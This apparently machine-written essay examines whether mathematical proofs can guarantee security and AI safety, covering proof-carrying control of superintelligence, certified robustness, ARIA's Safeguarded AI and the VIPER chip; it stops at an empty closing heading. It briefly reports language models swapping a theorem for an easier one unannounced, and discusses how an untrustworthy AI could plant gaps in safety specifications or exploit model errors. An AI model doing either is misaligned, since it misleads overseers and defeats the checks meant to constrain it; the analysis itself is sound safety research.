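De Millo, Lipton and Perlis worried about proofs that nobody would want to read, but AI systems now produce important proofs that experts want to read and can't follow. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the only acceptable value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because guessing one value settles the values of all the others connected to it. The conjecture is that telling puzzles whose best solution breaks only a few rules apart from those in which every solution breaks almost all the rules is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

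The proof came with a certificate in Lean, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had to ask an AI model to combine claims from all over the paper to find out what one of the main components was supposed to achieve.

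The certificate establishes that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the kernel worked. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Unique Games Conjecture. For example, "at least as hard as any problem in NP" means that for every NP problem, an efficient program can translate it into one of these puzzles. If somebody left out "efficient", Lean would still certify the theorem, but it would be trivial, because a program with unlimited time could solve the original problem itself and then output a ready-made puzzle of the right type.

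Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes replace a theorem with an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent. An expert can usually compare the proved statement with the original conjecture without understanding any of the proof.

The certificate also doesn't show why the theorem is true, which matters to people who want to build on it. Shoup understood exactly where OAEP's proof failed, and this helped him design a modified scheme with a complete proof. A designer who has only a certificate can't tell which features of the system the proof depends on, and so needs a new proof to know whether even a small change is harmless.

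## The argument that no intelligence can defeat a proof

A machine can check a proof that no human understands, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Tegmark and Omohundro build their plan for controlling superintelligent AI on this fact. Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- No intelligence can prove a false statement, and a simple program can check any proof it offers.
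- People can define harmful actions precisely enough for a proof to rule them out.
- Engineers can build machines that behave as their mathematical models predict.
- Therefore, if every dangerous machine acts only after checking a proof that the action is safe, no intelligence can use those machines to cause harm.

The plan extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want drones, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI to work the same way. For example, a drone's hardware would keep the motors off until it had checked a proof that the flight obeyed the rules. An AI could write the code and the proof, but it would not write the checker.

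Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect the AI systems that run under these rules to be ordinary code. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would then translate those methods into code with a proof. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks.

### Checking the proof

The premise about proofs is the best supported of the three. No attacker, however clever, can make a false statement true. But a machine acts on its checker's result, and checkers can have bugs, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. A checker with only 300 lines of code has fewer places for bugs.

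In 2023 the main practical objection was that proofs took too much work. Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it correct the "two really hard steps", and hoped AI would soon take them over. That hope has largely come true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years.

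A less obvious problem is that the plan relies on cryptography. Before acting, a machine might check a digital signature to confirm that the right people had given permission. Nobody has proved that forging such a signature is impossible, so the argument that a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible doesn't rule it out. Public-key signatures depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and AI systems found weaknesses in some deployed cryptography this autumn. If an attacker could forge signatures, a machine might accept a false permission even if its hardware and proof checker worked perfectly.

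### Defining harm

Some rules are fairly easy to write down, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody should be able to get into a computer without valid credentials. Even this rule needs care, because a thief who steals a password has valid credentials.

"Never give harmful advice" is much harder. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers can substitute something measurable, but a system good at planning may satisfy the substitute without achieving its purpose. A household robot might obey a rule never to push anyone with more than a certain force, and still leave a pan of hot oil where a toddler can reach it.

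Specifying what outsiders must not do to a system is usually easier than specifying what the system must not do to everyone else. A proof that no outsider can alter a bank's records only has to describe the bank's system, but a proof that a program will never damage any other computer on the internet would have to describe all those computers, including flaws their owners haven't found.

Steve Omohundro has since said that he is mainly interested in protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, and that coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. That makes the plan more realistic. But rules for the protected machines won't stop an AI that can do harm without touching them, for example by persuading people to do something dangerous.

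People also have to write the rules, and Tegmark and Omohundro want them to do this with help from advanced AI. An untrustworthy AI could suggest a definition with a gap in it, and every later proof that used the definition would be correct but still allow the harm it was meant to rule out.

### A guarantee against every attacker, up to a fixed distance

Image classifiers, programs that label photographs, show what a proof can achieve when the specification is simple. An attacker can often make an ordinary classifier mislabel a photo by changing it so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers proposed many defences that others soon broke. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the label.

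In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a precise guarantee for a method called randomized smoothing, which works like this:

1. Make many copies of the photo and add random noise to each.
2. Ask the classifier to label every copy.
3. Use the most common label as the answer.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p of more than 1/2 on each noisy copy. The answer then stays the same for every change to the photo smaller than

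R = σ × z(p)

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that has a fraction p of a bell curve below it. For p = 84%, z is about 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of about 0.5.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original photo, and changing the photo moves the whole cloud. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between two labels, directly across the cloud's path. In that case, if 84% of the copies are on the correct side, the cloud's centre is one standard deviation from the boundary. The attacker has to move the cloud that far before half of the copies get the wrong label.

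This argument doesn't limit the attacker's computing power or rely on a hardness assumption. In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a sample. Cohen and his colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photo and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong.

Certified accuracy is the share of test photos that the classifier labels correctly both as they are and after any change up to a given size. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, Cohen and his colleagues reached 49% for changes up to 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and others raised this to 71% in 2022 by using another AI model to remove the noise before classifying. For changes up to 3, however, they reached only 13%, compared with 12% in 2019. These are historical results rather than current records. In 2024 Huanran Chen and colleagues reached more than 70% for changes up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a collection of much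 smaller images.

A radius of 0.5 is very small. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each colour value, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical ImageNet photo has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by a third of one brightness step, out of 255, slightly exceeds the radius. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.7, more than three times the radius.

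Even a superintelligence can't change a certified label by altering the photo within the radius. But the theorem doesn't cover larger changes, including ones a child could make with a sticker. The classifier might still label the altered photo correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee is possible because the specification requires only that the label stay the same, so it doesn't have to define what is in the picture. Nobody can write a formula that is true of all photos of dogs and no others. The guarantee also holds when the label is wrong, so a user can calculate the radius for a new photo but can't tell from it whether the label is correct.

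### World models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted guarantees about what happens in the world, which are harder to obtain than guarantees about labels. Their authors include Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
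- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate.

For a self-driving car, the world model might describe the sensors, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules, and the verifier might prove that the chance of breaking an important rule is below some limit. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still held, and switch to a simpler backup system if they didn't.

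Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options:

| Component | A weak version | A stronger version | The most ambitious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have audited | A model that provably agrees with the laws of physics, or a guarantee for all possible worlds |
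| Specification | Human judges' impressions | Handwritten rules for a few properties | A complete description of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests with a known limit on what they have missed | A proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The definition is more modest than the 2023 argument because it allows a small probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory helped engineers bring the rate below 0.4% per decade without proving that bridges can't collapse.

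One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. For example, it can list a range of things a pedestrian might do, and the verifier must show that the car is safe in every case. The range has to be wide enough to include what the pedestrian actually does, but a very wide range may leave the car unable to move.

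The model can also include a figure for its own unreliability. Suppose it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given second. If a car provably obeys the specification in the model, it obeys it in reality with probability at least

(1 − 0.000001)^n

for n seconds. That is about 92% for a day, but for a year it is only 2 × 10^-14, which is no guarantee at all. The calculation also treats errors in the model as accidents. An intelligent adversary would look for situations that the model gets wrong and bring them about, so an error rate measured in ordinary use could be far too low.

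Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough for safety. This doesn't follow, because an AI could do harm by understanding only the part of the world its plan depends on, while a proof of safety has to cover every way it could do harm.

Their best reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't show that the assumptions will hold against an attacker who is much better at finding exceptions than the people who wrote them.

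### Whether machines can match their models

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He observed that nobody had a guarantee of the proposed kind for any engineered system in physical use. Such guarantees would be worth a lot of money even without a threat from AI, so if they were practical, some should already exist.

His main example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software. The proofs didn't cover the landing or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed around a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

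Living things are even harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety, but Dickson replied that predicting whether an unfamiliar sequence could harm people might require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from, and a scan of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

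Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A machine with a manufacturing defect or a hidden component might look exactly like the one in the proof.

Omohundro answered that nobody needs to verify every existing machine, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. He added that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits. Citing experts in the field, he also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, which he thought would make formal methods much more widely useful.

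That forecast was right and, if anything, too cautious. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he thought modelling the world and specifying what to prove would be harder. The proofs of 2026 are consistent with his view, since most concern mathematics or software.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Omohundro has the better argument here, because physicists are unlikely to revise the theory in a way that affects a drone or a computer chip. The bigger problem is that nobody can calculate a drone's behaviour from the theory of elementary particles, so engineers have to simplify, and they may leave out something that matters. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this difficulty, and their list of open problems includes finding limits on the errors that arise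 when people describe a physical device as a computation. Until somebody solves that problem, the premise that machines can match their models is a research goal.

The memory fault Rowhammer shows how a simplification can fail. In the usual model of a computer, a program can change a memory cell only by writing to it. In some real chips, activity in neighbouring cells disturbs the cell between them, so a program can change data it has no permission to touch. The chips obey the known laws of physics, and the proofs about the simplified computer remain valid.

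Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They believe that building superintelligence with present knowledge would kill everyone, but they don't demand a proof of safety first. They think a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is "probably not possible even in principle", because we might be wrong about how the world works. They also don't think a proof would be worth what it would take, since they accept that societies should take justified risks. They object to building superintelligence now because they expect disaster, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody has proved it safe.

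Their argument is convincing against a proof that a whole AI system will behave well, but weaker against Omohundro's narrower aim. A proof that a lock's software never opens for the wrong code is useful even if the lock's metal could fail, because an attacker then has to break the metal.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the guaranteed safe approach into practice. David Dalrymple launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical safety guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeeper" systems that check such guarantees.

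The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a plan to fund a specialised team to train AI for this work, because he now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went towards tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although existing projects could finish.

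Nora Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. The programme will end in late 2027, and its first priority is cybersecurity. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new projects sharing £22 million. They aim to prove properties of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

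There is good evidence that this narrower goal is achievable. In an earlier US military research programme, attackers spent a long time trying to break systems with verified components, including the seL4 kernel on a helicopter that could carry a crew, but they failed to break those components. ARIA (2026) describes the aim of such work as "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification", which is much less than safety from any intelligence.

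ARIA said it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change doesn't show that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. Ammann still hopes to move on to power grids and medical devices. But her plan confirms two of the difficulties that critics raised. As AI takes over the search for proofs, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and outsiders still need a way to know that a proof is about the system they are using.

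### Whether proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe. They base this partly on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, published in 1930, which shows that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

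For a finite computer with a complete description, the first step is correct, because a proof could in principle check every state the computer can reach. But a memory of only one kilobyte has 2^8,000 possible states, so the proof might be far too long to write down. Failure to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

The second step is weaker. Some combination opens the lock with twenty dials, so nobody can prove that getting in is impossible. But a thief with a limited number of tries, however intelligent, has almost no chance of finding that combination.

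The theorem establishes even less about physical systems. If the axioms describe the dials on a door's lock but not the door's hinges, no one can prove from them that the door will stay shut. Gödel's theorem then guarantees only that some imaginable door fits the description and comes open. The real door might still stay shut, for example because its hinges are welded.

### The claim that safety can never be proved

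Other researchers have used a different theorem to argue the opposite. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) concludes that strictly containing a superintelligence is theoretically infeasible. A journal published the paper in 2021, and many news reports presented it as a proof that nobody could make advanced AI safe.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can answer this question correctly for every program. If there were one, somebody could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what the method predicted. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sets out how the result extends to safety:

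1. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program will ever take some harmful action.
2. Choose any harmless program, and write a new one that runs it to the end and then takes the harmful action.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when the original one finishes.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect checker.

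This proof is valid, but it is about a checker that must be right about every possible program. CSER replies that engineers need answers only about the programs they intend to run, and can write those programs to be easy to analyse. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can decide every mathematical statement.

Proof-carrying code avoids the problem in the same way. A computer runs only the programs that arrive with a valid proof. It will reject some harmless programs, but it never has to determine whether a program without a valid proof is harmless.

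Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligence would contain a program that can run any other program, so nobody could choose one that was easy to analyse. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that solving the problems people care about doesn't require doing so.

Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't rule out every useful proof. The seL4 kernel can run programs that its developers have never seen. Its proofs establish that, under the listed assumptions, no program can use the kernel to change memory without permission. They don't predict what those programs will do or whether they will ever finish. The halting problem rules out a general method for predicting behaviour, but a proof can often limit behaviour without predicting it.

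CSER accepts that complex AI may still be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences. It is hard to prove that the next word from one of today's language models will be harmless, because the calculation involves billions of learned numbers and nobody has a formula for harm. The halting problem is not the main source of unpredictability in these models, because a typical one does a limited amount of arithmetic to produce each word, which makes it easy to prove that the calculation will finish.

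## Why outsiders find such claims hard to evaluate

One successful attack refutes the claim that no attack exists, but no number of failed attacks can confirm it. Most people who have to decide whether to rely on the claim, such as buyers, ministers and journalists, can't judge it by reading the proof either. They go by what they can see, such as a working product, a confident designer, an unclaimed prize or the word "proved". A seller can have any of these even if the product is insecure.

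### A product that works

In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier writes that someone testing an encryption product can watch it encrypt and decrypt a file and still not know whether it is secure. In 2006 a programmer working on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed code that supplied most of the randomness for making keys. A computer running Debian could then produce only about 32,768 different keys of a given type and length, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The keys still encrypted and decrypted correctly, and nearly two years passed before anyone reported the flaw.

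Testing works better against accidents than against attacks. A bridge that has survived many storms will probably survive the next one, because storms aren't aimed at its weakest bolt. Schneier says an attacker will repeatedly make exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time.

Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign of 2001 turned test results into a universal claim. Early in 2002 the security researcher David Litchfield described a series of holes in Oracle's software, some of which could let outsiders take over a server. Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's chief security officer, thought the criticism of the slogan was unfair, because the slogan referred to fourteen independent security evaluations that the company's database had passed. But evaluators check a product against a fixed list of requirements, and customers could hardly have guessed that "Can't break in" meant "has passed fourteen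 evaluations". Oracle kept the word, and in 2006 it launched a support service called Unbreakable Linux.

### A designer who can't break the design

In 1998 Schneier wrote that people of any skill level can invent ciphers they can't break themselves. The writer Cory Doctorow later named this Schneier's law. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier notes that the idea is much older. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, remarked in 1864 that almost everyone who dabbles in deciphering believes they can build a cipher nobody else can read.

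Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, recounts in its manual that at college in the early 1970s he devised a cipher he thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

Designers fix the weaknesses they notice, leaving the ones they can't see. Suppose nine out of ten amateur ciphers are weak, and an amateur has a 20% chance of noticing when their own cipher is weak. If the amateur finds nothing wrong, the chance that the cipher is weak falls only from 90% to 88%. If experts who would catch 95% of weaknesses also find nothing, it falls to about 26%.

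Repairs to a broken system don't help much if its original designer makes them. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (1999), Schneier imagined an engineer whose first three bridges collapse after a day, three days and two weeks. The fourth has stood for a month, but few people would want to drive across it.

Schneier advises asking designers what systems they have broken. That is a good way to filter out amateurs, but a good record doesn't guarantee a good design. OCB2 had a fatal mistake even though one of the field's leading cryptographers designed it.

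### A prize that nobody has won

Some sellers offer a prize for breaking their product and treat the lack of a winner as evidence that it is secure. This is reasonable only if the prize is worth the effort and the rules allow the attacks a real thief would use. The $100 prize for factoring RSA-129, for example, was not what motivated the hundreds of volunteers who factored it.

In December 2013 the messaging company Telegram offered $200,000 to anyone who could decrypt certain messages sent through its service. Contestants could see the encrypted traffic but could not tamper with it, which a real attacker might do. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, who worked on a rival app, responded with a deliberately terrible system made of parts that experts already knew were weak. He challenged Telegram's developers to break it under the same restrictions, to show that even a bad system could survive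 such a contest.

Nobody won Telegram's prize, but a user who ignored the contest's rules reported a flaw that could have let the company's servers read supposedly secret chats. Telegram paid him $100,000 and allowed tampering in its next contest.

Bitfi held a similar contest in 2018 for its wallet, a $120 device for spending cryptocurrency, which the company and its promoter, the antivirus pioneer John McAfee, called "unhackable". They offered $100,000, and later $250,000, to anyone who could extract the coins from a wallet that Bitfi had prepared. But the device calculated the key to the coins each time the owner typed in a secret phrase and didn't store the key permanently, so a contestant without the phrase had almost nothing to steal.

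Within weeks, researchers had taken control of the Bitfi wallet's software, and Saleem Rashid, a teenager, had it running the video game *Doom*. McAfee correctly replied that nobody had taken any coins. At the end of August, Rashid and Ryan Castellucci showed that they could recover the key from a wallet its owner had used. Bitfi then closed the contest and stopped calling the wallet unhackable.

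### A method that nobody may see

Outsiders cannot check a claim when its technical details are secret. In 2019 the Californian start-up Crown Sterling announced TIME AI, an encryption system it hoped would replace RSA. The company also claimed to have found patterns in prime numbers that could break RSA. It paid $115,000 to sponsor Black Hat, a large security conference, and give a talk there. A heckler accused it of fraud, and the organisers disowned the talk. In a post collected in *Entries Tagged "Schneier's Law"*, Schneier called the company "complete and utter snake oil". Ars Technica reported that TIME AI was not yet a product and that Crown Sterling had not published technical details of how it worked.

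Crown Sterling sued the organisers. In its complaint (Crown Sterling, 2019), it blamed "a small group of detractors" and suggested that people with a stake in existing encryption feared disruption. The complaint is about the sponsorship contract and the audience's behaviour and doesn't explain how the encryption works, so a court could have decided every point in it without learning whether TIME AI was secure.

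The next month the company announced that it had broken two 256-bit RSA keys in about 50 seconds on a laptop. Security Boulevard's *Crown Sterling Claims to Factor RSA Keylengths First Factored Twenty Years Ago* (2019) explains that nobody had ever considered keys that short secure. Even the RSA-129 challenge of 1977 used a 426-bit number. But someone who didn't know this would have thought a laptop had broken the encryption that protects banks.

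According to Schneier, the company said it was withholding its results because publishing a way to break encryption would be irresponsible. This excuse is hard to judge because it is sometimes valid. Anthropic and OpenAI are also keeping their new attacks secret.

People who claim to have an attack can prove it without revealing the method. Hallam-Baker (2019), in *Crown Sterling debunked*, asked why the company didn't solve the RSA-1024 challenge by factoring a published 309-digit number, which nobody was known to have done. Anyone could have checked the answer, and the factors alone wouldn't have shown how the company found them. People with an attack can also let a trusted outsider confirm it, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did for part of the labs' discovery. A seller who claims that a secret cipher is secure can't offer a comparable demonstration, because the claim covers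 every possible attack.

### VIPER, the chip with a proof

Publishing a proof helps only if someone competent checks it and compares it with the product. Few people can check such a proof, and fewer can also make the comparison. A mathematician may follow every step of a proof about SSH without knowing what a server does when half a packet arrives, and an engineer who knows that may not be able to follow the proof. Outside specialists found that much of the claimed proof for the VIPER microprocessor didn't exist.

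The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER in the 1980s for equipment that lives depend on, such as aircraft controls. Tests couldn't rule out a mistake in the design. There are 2^64 ways to choose two 32-bit numbers, so testing every possible addition would take 585 years at a billion per second. John Cullyer and his colleagues wanted a proof instead. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, explains that they described the chip at four levels:

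1. What each instruction should do
2. The stages the chip goes through to carry out an instruction
3. The chip's main components and what each should do
4. The individual logic gates, in enough detail to make the chip

The proof had to show that the gates would do what the top level required. In 1987 Cullyer and his colleague Clive Pygott wrote that they had used formal methods for this purpose. Charter Technologies, a small firm licensed to sell VIPER technology, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected critical military equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

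RSRE had meanwhile hired researchers at the University of Cambridge to check the upper levels by computer. Cullyer's handwritten proof connecting the first two levels had taken three weeks. Avra Cohn's computer-checked version took six months and more than a million steps, and it uncovered obvious errors in the description of the second level. In that description, for example, the chip tested whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one it had just fetched. The real chip didn't have these errors, but Cullyer's proof couldn't have been right.

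Cohn then tried to connect the first level directly to the third, but stopped in May 1988 before finishing the proof. She warned that people might take the claims about VIPER as assurances that its design couldn't fail, which "could have catastrophic results". According to a *Computer Weekly* article passed on by Windley (1990) in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, Charter later said that it hadn't seen her report until mid-1989.

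NASA commissioned another review from Computational Logic, a Texan company. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found gaps throughout the chain:

- The only finished formal proof connected the first two levels, and nothing connected it to the levels below.
- RSRE had compared the third and fourth levels by simulation, without proving that its tests covered every case.
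- RSRE had translated descriptions by hand from one computer language to another, without proving that the translation was correct.

The top-level specification was also incomplete. VIPER had a safety feature that stopped the chip if its memory took too long to respond, but the specification had no way to describe time. The specification also didn't define negative numbers, so a programmer couldn't have used it to prove that the chip would add 5 and −3 correctly.

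Brock and Hunt concluded that engineers had simulated and checked VIPER extensively, but that it "has not been formally verified". Their verdict might have been suspect because their company was developing a rival chip with a proof, but Cullyer had written "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft, and the project's leader, John Kershaw, acknowledged in the report's foreword that the proof was incomplete.

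By then, companies had relied on the claim. The Australian company Teknis had spent 18 months developing a railway signalling system around VIPER before it learned of the criticism, and in 1990 it threatened to sue. Marconi, which made prototype chips, complained that nobody had shown it either report. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that nobody had proved the design. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 towards its possible legal costs. Charter stopped trading on May 2 and abandoned the case, according to a newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991).

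Three weeks later a minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved" in a formal mathematical sense. He said he still considered it the best design available for safety-critical work, although none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it (Hansard, 1991).

No judge ever ruled on what counts as a proof. Martyn Thomas, the head of a software company, later defended VIPER by arguing that if only fully formal derivations count, most of mathematics is unproven. He was right about mathematics, but VIPER's proof had missing steps as well as informal ones. Cohn had given the designers a long list of results to compare by eye, and described some of the addition and subtraction results as "neither obviously correct nor incorrect". Mathematicians wouldn't normally accept that even as an informal proof.

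The minister also said that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design, so a customer who judged the claim by the chip's performance would have had no reason to doubt it. The chip may well have been correct even though the claim about its proof was false.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an argument that survives expert review may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how this affects very small stated risks. Let X be the failure people are worried about, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

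P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. A security proof gives a figure only for P(X | A), but users want to know P(X).

Suppose a theorem limits the attacker's chance of success to 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument for the product's security has a flaw, and a 1% chance that the product fails if it does. The total is

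3 × 10^-39 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-5

or one in 100,000. Almost all of this comes from the possible flaw. If the designers used longer keys and lowered the bound to 2^-256, the total would still be one in 100,000. The bound is useful because it rules out some ways of failing, such as a lucky guess, but it isn't the probability that the product will fail.

A 1% chance of failure may be too optimistic when somebody is looking for the flaw. Ord and his colleagues were writing about accidents, such as an asteroid impact or a disaster at a particle accelerator. But if an attacker can find and exploit every serious flaw, the chance of failure is the chance that one exists. Sellers who promise protection against any intelligence have to assume such an attacker, so they need a more reliable argument than other sellers do.

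### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Counting past mistakes is one way to estimate the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals in which about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even that range is probably too low, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

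Another way to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed is to count its steps. One argument that the RHIC particle accelerator wouldn't destroy the Earth put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year, and had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the stated risk. In 2005 Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who now advocates provably safe AI, found a gap in the case for the accelerator's safety. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. They repaired the argument, but the accelerator had already been running for five years.

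Ord and colleagues also recommend estimating the reliability of the theory, the model and the calculation separately. For a security proof, these roughly correspond to the hardness assumption, the adversary model and the proof itself. Suppose the assumption has a 99% chance of being true, the model has a 98% chance of fitting the product, and the proof has a 99.5% chance of being correct. If these are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

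0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 96.5%

Perfect machine checking would remove only the last source of doubt, and raise the total to 97%.

These figures can be criticized as guesses, because there is no large collection of similar security proofs with a known failure rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such proofs has a serious flaw, somebody would have to examine about 3,000 of them thoroughly and find no serious flaws. But the seller lacks this evidence too, and would need about 10^39 flawless proofs to support a flaw rate below 2^-128 with the same confidence.

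The guesses also don't have to be accurate to show that the seller's number is wrong:

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of failure if there is one | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |

The objection is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one row, and the difference between the first and last rows matters a great deal to a buyer. But even the last total is more than 10^29 times as large as 2^-128.

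The same problem arises in physics, where Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number is not robust, because an error in the estimate is much more likely than the disaster.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and people who have to make a choice can't avoid relying on rough estimates.

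Ord and colleagues apply their argument to their own paper, which might also contain a mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take stated risks at face value. In the example with the 2^-128 bound, the remaining 10% chance that they are right still gives a total risk of about one in a million.

How much a small risk matters depends on what is at stake, so the argument does not count equally against everything, even though nobody can be completely certain that anything is safe. For an online shop, a one in 100,000 chance that its encryption fails is probably minor compared with the chance that an employee gives away a password. Ord and colleagues consider an accident that would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of the accident has to be below about 1.5 × 10^-7, and one in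 100,000 is about 65 times too high.

A second argument can reduce the risk if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This is the reason to encrypt a message twice, with methods that rely on different assumptions. But if both methods run on the same phone, an attacker who controls the phone can read the message before it is encrypted.

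## What a claim must show before it is relied on

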